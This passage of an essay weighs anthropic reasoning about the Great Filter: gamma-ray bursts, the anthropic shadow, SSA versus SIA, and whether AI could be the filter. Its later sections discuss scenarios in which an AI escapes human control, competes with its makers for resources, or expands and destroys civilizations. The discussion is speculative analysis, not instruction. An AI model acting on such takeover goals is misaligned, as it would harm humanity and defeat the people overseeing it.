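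Ćirković and Branislav Vukotić later simulated the idea. *On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology* (2007) uses a burst rate that falls exponentially and allows for other hazards that could add to the effect. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009) models a million habitable planets. When each burst is very likely to reset a planet, life across the model galaxy advances in steps, because the bursts hold back many planets, which then develop together.

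This shared timing also weakens the explanation. By Annis's figures, the average gap between bursts two billion years ago was about 100 million years. Gaps vary at random, so roughly one in eight would have lasted at least 200 million years. With about ten gaps in every billion years, the Galaxy probably had a long enough one well before ours. Since a gap protects every planet at once, a civilization would have had to arise on only one planet with suitable land animals. Bursts could have delayed the first civilizations, but we would still need another difficult step to explain why none arose in an earlier gap.

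It is also doubtful that bursts are so deadly. The gamma rays reach only one side of a planet, and most of the harm comes afterwards, when chemical changes in the atmosphere destroy much of the ozone layer for about a decade. Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026), in *Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy*, asked when this ozone loss could have wiped out our ancestors. Until about 540 million years ago, life had no ozone layer to depend on. Our ancestors then lived in water until about 350 million years ago, and later spent much of their time underground or active only at night. That leaves 100 to 200 million years when they were exposed, and the expected number of dangerous bursts in that time is at most about 0.35.

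Sade and colleagues conclude that bursts limit advanced life only much closer to the centre of the Galaxy, and do little to explain the silence. But their timeline comes from the one lineage we know succeeded, and lineages on other planets may have spent much longer in daylight. Their estimate that evolution could recover within about 100 million years is more useful here, because it doesn't depend on every lineage having been as lucky as ours.

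The exceptionally bright burst of October 2022 might suggest the opposite. *Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?* (2024) describes a model with very narrow jets, in which each part of the Galaxy suffers an extinction-level burst about once in 500 million years. But even if the model is right, about two thirds of 200-million-year periods would have no such burst, so bursts at this rate couldn't hold back life across the whole Galaxy today. It's also uncertain whether conditions are still improving. In the galaxy simulations of *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood* (2026), habitable time eventually accumulates more slowly, because extinctions remove inhabited or habitable planets faster than new ones form.

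A dangerous past might lead us to expect more visible civilizations. *Life-hostile conditions in the early universe can increase the present-day odds* (Olson 2017) considers civilizations that expand and take over planets where others would have evolved. Removing some early civilizations leaves more room for late ones, which makes our own arrival look unusually early. If we assume that we arrived at a typical time, we have to raise our estimate of how easily intelligent life evolves on planets that escape disaster. In Olson's earlier calculations, assuming a more dangerous early universe increased the expected number of visible civilizations in all 81 scenarios. The result assumes that we are typical, which is a form of SSA, and the expected number can still be well below one. Even so, we can't add past catastrophes to the early filter without also revising our estimates of the other steps.

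### Could a lucky planet be a fragile one?

Turchin suggests that natural hazards could still contribute to a late filter. If the Earth has survived mainly by luck, it may be close to a long-overdue disaster, which human activity could then trigger. His main example is a jump to a very hot, humid climate. The Earth has been about 15°C warmer than now without such a jump, so one might place the threshold between 15°C and 45°C of warming. Turchin thinks the shadow could justify dividing these figures by ten, to between 1.5°C and 4.5°C.

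Whether luck implies fragility depends on how the planet survived. A plane that returns from battle full of holes may break up on landing, but a tank that every shell missed is as strong as any other. Turchin accepts this distinction and doesn't apply his argument to gamma-ray bursts, since we can't make them more likely. On climate, he points out that the Sun was dimmer during earlier warm periods and that there may have been less frozen methane under the sea floor. These are good reasons not to treat past temperatures as a guarantee of safety, and they hold whether or not the anthropic shadow is real. But no similar reason supports the division by ten. If the record of past warm periods is reliable evidence, as Thomas's argument implies, our survival is a reason to think the threshold is higher, not lower.

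Fragility would also have to be nearly universal to matter much for the Great Filter. If even a small share of planets have stable climates, most survivors will probably be on those planets, as in the example where 1% of planets are safe. Nearly all civilizations on fragile planets would also have to push their climates past the threshold before they learned to control them or live elsewhere.

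## Do the rules of anthropic reasoning put the filter ahead of us, and could it be AI?

Sterilization could be a large part of the early filter, but nobody has measured how often it happens on other planets. Until someone does, how much the silence should worry us depends partly on what we can infer from our own existence about s, the chance that a planet escapes sterilization up to our stage.

Suppose N × b is a million, so a million planets would produce civilizations like ours if nothing sterilized them. Let s be either 1 or one in a million. Let l, the chance that a civilization like ours becomes visible, also be either 1 or one in a million, and treat the four combinations as equally likely at the start. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. The last two columns give the probability of each combination given the silence.

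| | s | l | Civilizations that reach our stage | Chance of silence | Probability if our existence tells us nothing about s | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Late filter only | 1 | 10^−6 | 1,000,000 | 37% | 21% | almost 100% |
| Sterilization only | 10^−6 | 1 | 1 | 37% | 21% | 1 in a million |
| Both | 10^−6 | 10^−6 | 1 | almost 100% | 58% | 3 in a million |

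The probability that we face no late filter starts at 50%. If our existence is no evidence about s, the silence lowers it to 21%. SSA gives this result if the reference class contains only observers at our stage and the universe is large enough for someone to reach that stage whatever the value of s. SIA instead weights each combination by the number of civilizations that reach our stage. "Late filter only" has a million times as many such civilizations as "sterilization only", so the probability of no late filter falls to about one in a million.

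You can reach the same figure without SIA. If all planets face the same rate of sterilization, the Earth was certain to survive with s = 1 and had a one in a million chance with s = 10^−6. Anyone who counts the Earth's survival as evidence, as Thomas does, should therefore favour s = 1 by a million to one, which again leaves about a one in a million chance of no late filter. A believer in the anthropic shadow would ignore the Earth's survival and stay at 21%. So rejecting the shadow lowers the estimated risk from volcanoes but can make a late filter more likely, because if sterilization doesn't explain the silence, something else must.

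The effect is much weaker if we are also unsure about biology. Suppose N × b is equally likely to be a million or 1. Given the silence, the chance of no late filter is then 34%, and counting the Earth's survival as evidence lowers it only to 21%, since the difficulty could still lie in the biological steps. Under SIA the chance is still only about two in a million, because SIA favours easy biology as well as rare sterilization. If sterilization rates differ from planet to planet, the Earth's survival is only weak evidence about s.

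### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

Katja Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, made the general case for a late filter with a small example. There are three planets and three stages of life, and we are at the middle stage. The filter may come before the first stage, between the first and second, or after the second, and in each case one planet gets through. If the filter comes before the first stage, only that planet ever has life, so there are three populations, one at each stage. If it comes between the first and second, there are three populations at the first stage and one at each of the others, or five in total. If it comes after the second, the total is seven.

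Under SIA, the three possibilities therefore start with weights of 3:5:7. Once we learn that we are at the middle stage, only the populations at that stage count, and the weights become 1:1:3. The probability that the filter is ahead has risen from 1/3 to 3/5. With a realistic number of planets, the last weight would be enormous instead of 3.

Under SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains only observers at our stage, the probability of a filter ahead stays at 1/3. If it contains everyone at all three stages, the share of observers at our stage is 1/3, 1/5 or 3/7, depending on where the filter is, and the probability rises to about 45%. Grace's honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, found that SSA gives different results with some parameters, while SIA reliably raises the expected risk of extinction. Her summary, *Anthropic principles agree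 on bigger future*, explains that SSA changes the odds only for filter steps between stages that the reference class at least partly includes.

A reference class that includes our distant descendants brings in the doomsday argument. Suppose a visible civilization eventually has a million times as many observers as a civilization at our stage, all of them in the class. Then only about one observer in a million is at our stage if every civilization becomes visible, compared with about half if one civilization in a million does. Given that we are at this stage, the chance of no late filter is about one in two million with the numbers in the table, even lower than under SIA.

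SIA usually cancels the doomsday argument. It gives a world with a thousand times as many future people a thousand times the weight, which offsets the low chance of being among that world's earliest people. But we don't know how many civilizations are at our stage now, and a late filter allows for more of them. SSA then favors a late filter because it makes our position more typical, and SIA favors it because it makes our position more common. In this case SIA strengthens the doomsday argument, as *SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument* points out.

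In *Beware Future Filters* (2010), Hanson said that Grace's argument had drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity. He calculated that if even a tenth of the filter, measured in orders of magnitude, is still ahead of us, we have less than a 1% chance of starting a wave of colonization. He still thought it most likely that almost all of the filter was behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, but he wasn't willing to risk our future on that being true.

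One reason for doubt is that SIA leads to such confident conclusions. In an example from Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord, you attend two equally convincing lectures. One implies that civilizations can expand at no more than 10% of the speed of light, and the other implies 90%. With slower expansion, roughly a thousand times as many civilizations can reach our stage undisturbed, so SIA makes you 99.9% sure of the first lecture. Likewise, in Grace's argument, even if you began with only a one in a billion chance that half of the filter was ahead, and otherwise expected almost none of it to be ahead, SIA would make you fairly confident that half of it was.

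### What follows if SIA is right?

Lukas Finnveden worked out what SIA implies about civilizations that spread between galaxies. If their probes travel at 80% of the speed of light, they could have reached us by now from about 1.7 × 10^16 Earth-like planets. Call this number N, and let f be the fraction of planets that produce such a civilization. The chance that none has reached us is about e^(−Nf). SIA favours larger values of f in proportion to f, because they generally come with more civilizations at our stage. Finnveden's starting probabilities are nearly flat across the orders of magnitude that matter, so the final weight on f is close to

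f × e^(−Nf)

This is largest when Nf is 1, which makes f about 6 × 10^−17. The median is slightly lower, at 3.9 × 10^−17. SIA favors values of f about as high as the silence allows, so other civilizations should be common but mostly too far away to have arrived yet. On average, colonists from Earth would be first to only 5% of the space they could reach, and other civilizations would otherwise have eventually taken 64% of that 5%.

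These results sound much more hopeful than Grace's, but they don't refute her argument, because Finnveden left out extreme late filters. Finnveden assumed that at least one civilization in 10,000 at our stage goes on to spread between galaxies. Finnveden accepts that SIA would otherwise put a lot of weight on much lower odds, but excluded them because a civilization with almost no chance of spreading can do little about the distant future.

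Finnveden prefers a different approach, anthropic decision theory. It takes into account that everyone in our position will make the same choice, but it doesn't treat our existence as evidence that there are many civilizations like ours. In the four-case table, "late filter only" has a million civilizations, each with a one in a million chance of a vast future, while "sterilization only" has a single civilization that is certain to have one. The expected number of vast futures is the same in both cases, and so is the chance of silence. Someone who wants to do the most good overall should therefore give the two cases equal weight when deciding what to do, even though SIA makes "late filter only" a million times more likely.

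Xu and Shulman (2021), in *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, accept SIA for the sake of argument and reach the opposite conclusion to Grace's. A civilization that colonized whole galaxies could use even a small part of its resources to simulate people like us, and these simulated people could vastly outnumber everyone at our stage on natural planets. If there were a trillion times as many of them in each galaxy as there would be people under a late filter that stopped everyone, SIA would favour successful colonization by a trillion to one. It would also imply that we are almost certainly in a simulation, and would give us little evidence about whether the filter outside it comes early or late.

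Xu and Shulman point out that under SIA, even a small chance that simulated people would be conscious is enough for their reply, because there would be so many of them. Someone who accepts Grace's argument can't easily reject this one for being too speculative. Some modelling supports the reply. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* estimates how many expanding civilizations there are. Under SIA it gives a high probability that there are many, while under SSA it gives more weight to our being alone. A discussion of the same model adds that SIA no longer implies doom once the calculation includes simulations.

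Our own prospects might still be poor. Simulating a civilization that spreads to the stars would take far more computing power than simulating one that stays at home, so whoever runs the simulation might switch it off before we get very far.

### An AI that expands is not a filter

Bostrom included hostile superintelligence in his list of possible late filters, and others have since developed the idea. In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) argues for AI largely by ruling out other candidates. He argues that climate change is slow enough for a civilization to respond to, and that nuclear weapons are hard to build and dangerous to use, whereas an AI could acquire its own goals and compete with its makers for resources. Bailey also rules out natural disasters, partly because the anthropic shadow makes us underestimate them. But that is a reason to take them more seriously, because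 any sterilizations the shadow hides would increase their share of the Great Filter.

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that civilizations will typically develop superintelligent AI before they can live on several planets, and that it will destroy them within 100 to 200 years after they become detectable by radio. Garrett optimistically assumes that one such civilization arises in the Galaxy every hundred years. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at any time, and radio searches would probably miss them.

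Garrett's argument could explain the lack of radio signals, but not the lack of colonization. At his rate, a hundred million civilizations would arise in ten billion years. If each built a superintelligent AI, the lack of colonization would mean that none of those AIs had spread across the Galaxy, although Garrett accepts that machines would be especially well suited to space travel.

Grace made the underlying objection in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. If an AI escapes human control and transforms much of the reachable universe, our star will have passed the entire Great Filter, even though machines rather than humans did the expanding. If this had happened often, part of the sky would already look artificial. Hanson agrees that if AIs had been turning everything into paperclips, "we'd see the paperclips out there". *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means unfriendly AI) makes the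 same point.

The silence is therefore evidence against expanding AIs as well as other expanding civilizations. Under SIA the evidence is much stronger, because a universe where civilizations usually produce such an AI can't contain many civilizations at our stage. Grace concludes that we are less likely than we thought to colonize space, whether peacefully or "horribly". Under SSA the conclusion depends on whether AIs belong to the reference class. If they do, a future with huge numbers of them would make us implausibly early, so we should not expect such a future. If they don't, an AI that replaced humanity would leave few later observers in the class, and the doomsday argument raises the probability we should give that outcome.

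AI could still be extremely dangerous without explaining the silence. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* gives the example of a universe in which intelligent life is extremely rare and has only a 10% chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. The early steps would then account for the silence. Even if the AI always destroyed itself too, this would reduce the number of visible civilizations only tenfold, whereas the filter has to account for a factor of around 10^20. So we can't infer from the silence whether the risk from AI is 1% or 90%. To estimate that risk, we have to look at how people build AI and whether they can control it.

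### Which AI outcomes would leave the sky silent?

AI can be the filter only if it stops its makers from expanding and does not expand visibly itself. Garrett suggests that AI systems that control weapons might escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both the civilization and its machines. *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) describes another possibility, in which populations shrink until they die out and their machines stop working because they were only ever tools. An AI might also survive but prevent expansion. The astronomer Sergey Popov suggests that civilizations will hand major decisions to AI, which may see no good reason to colonize the Galaxy.

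Or an AI might expand without our noticing. *The Dark Planet* suggests that it could compute at temperatures so low that it looked like dead rock, hide from older and more powerful rivals, or lose interest in a physical universe that seemed unbearably slow.

Any of these might happen to some civilizations, but they could be the filter only if they happened to virtually all. That is hard to reconcile with the usual reasons for fearing AI. Bailey argues that AIs with very different final goals would all seek resources, since resources help with almost any goal. If so, at least a few would seek them beyond their home planet.

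Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, makes a similar reply to Popov. Ivliev argues that once machines can run industry in space, sending out probes takes few resources and insures against disaster, and at least some civilizations would do it. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could produce in a few hours. A civilization that launched one probe a year could reach the roughly 10,000 star systems Ivliev counts within 100 light-years in about 20,000 years, including travel time.

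Ivliev expects this expansion to be quiet, without huge structures around stars, and concludes from the absence of alien probes near us that no old civilization within reach ever got this far. But nobody has searched the Solar System closely enough to rule out ten-kilogram probes. If expansion is this quiet, our failure to notice it is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

A very fast AI would be hard to see for a different reason, because it would arrive soon after its light. If AIs expand at 80% of the speed of light, about half of those that started at a given time and whose light has since reached us would not have arrived yet, ignoring the expansion of the universe. At 99%, only about 3% would not have arrived. If the AIs that had arrived destroyed everything in their path, we would not be here to observe them.

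This is an anthropic shadow in space instead of time, and the same dispute applies. If we count the fact that nothing has overrun us as evidence, fast AIs explain the silence no better than slow ones, but if we don't, we can rule out very little from the empty sky. *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* considers the more extreme case of AIs that expand faster than light. It concedes that, if AI isn't going to destroy us, our existence suggests either that such travel is impossible or that AI rarely destroys civilizations.

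### Could a shadow hide the risks we create ourselves?

Catastrophes caused by new technology have no geological record, so, as Thomas says, we have little evidence about them. If we couldn't learn anything about these risks from our survival either, we would know even less. People sometimes argue that we can't learn anything from having avoided a nuclear war that would have killed everyone during the Cold War, because if it had happened, we wouldn't be here.

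Jessica Taylor tested this claim with a calculation. In it, there is only one inhabited world, and a cold war there would cause extinction with a probability of either 99% or 10%. Before considering any evidence, each risk level has a 50% chance of being the true one, and a cold war has a 50% chance of happening. A billion people live before the time when the cold war would occur, and another billion live after that time unless the war has caused extinction.

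You find yourself living after a cold war. Under SSA, this rules out every history without a cold war and every history that ended in extinction. The remaining histories have two billion people each, half of them in your position, so only the chance of survival matters. That chance is 1% if the risk is high and 90% if it is low, so the odds are 90 to 1 that the risk is low. SIA starts with a 43.6% probability of high risk instead of 50%, because extinction leaves fewer people, but it also arrives at odds of 90 to 1. The two rules agree because all the remaining histories have the same population.

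The odds are this long mainly because Taylor compares a 10% risk with near-certain extinction. If the higher risk were 50%, our survival would favour 10% by only 1.8 to 1. So our survival is good evidence against near-certain extinction in the Cold War, but weak evidence that the Cold War was safe. As with volcanoes, the shadow would return under SSA if there were many worlds and the reference class contained only people who lived after the Cold War.

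Taylor adds an argument from Michael Vassar that doesn't depend on this choice. Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors who would rebuild. If nuclear war were very likely and the shadow hid only the deadliest wars, we should expect to find traces of past nuclear wars.

We can learn even less about the risk from AI by looking at our survival so far. The systems people have lived with may be much less dangerous than the ones they build next, so a safe decade with current systems is poor evidence about future ones. The record is short and unrepresentative, and this would be just as serious a problem if nobody's existence depended on the outcome.

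Karlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, applies the shadow to the future instead. Karlin thinks that if superintelligent AI is coming soon and is likely to kill everyone, we should expect a smaller catastrophe to delay it. The most likely ones are a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a pandemic that people blame on AI.

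A simple calculation shows where the prediction comes from. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a war delays AI for long enough to make it safe, and that without a war humanity has a 10% chance of surviving AI. Humanity then survives in 19% of possible futures, 10% with the war and 9% without it. If we knew that we would survive, we should therefore expect a war with a probability of about 53%. But Karlin has to assume that we will survive, which is the point in question, whereas an argument about the past can at least start from the fact that we are here.

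Karlin tries to justify this with the strong self-sampling assumption, which treats your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments in a reference class. Futures in which humanity survives contain many more of these moments. But most of them would come long after our time, so by the doomsday argument, finding ourselves this early makes a long future less likely. To avoid this, Karlin supposes that our descendants will remember or simulate people like us in great numbers. The argument then requires much the same assumptions as Xu and Shulman's.

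Karlin accepts that the theory could be false, in which case we might build a dangerous AI and die. One commenter on the essay called the idea magic under a new name, since it has our future existence somehow protecting us now. Turchin, who is more sympathetic, objected that the war would not delay AI for long enough. The people living after the war would have to greatly outnumber everyone who lived before it, which Turchin thinks would take about a thousand years at roughly our present level of technology. Karlin expects a conventional war to delay AI by perhaps five years and a nuclear war by several decades.
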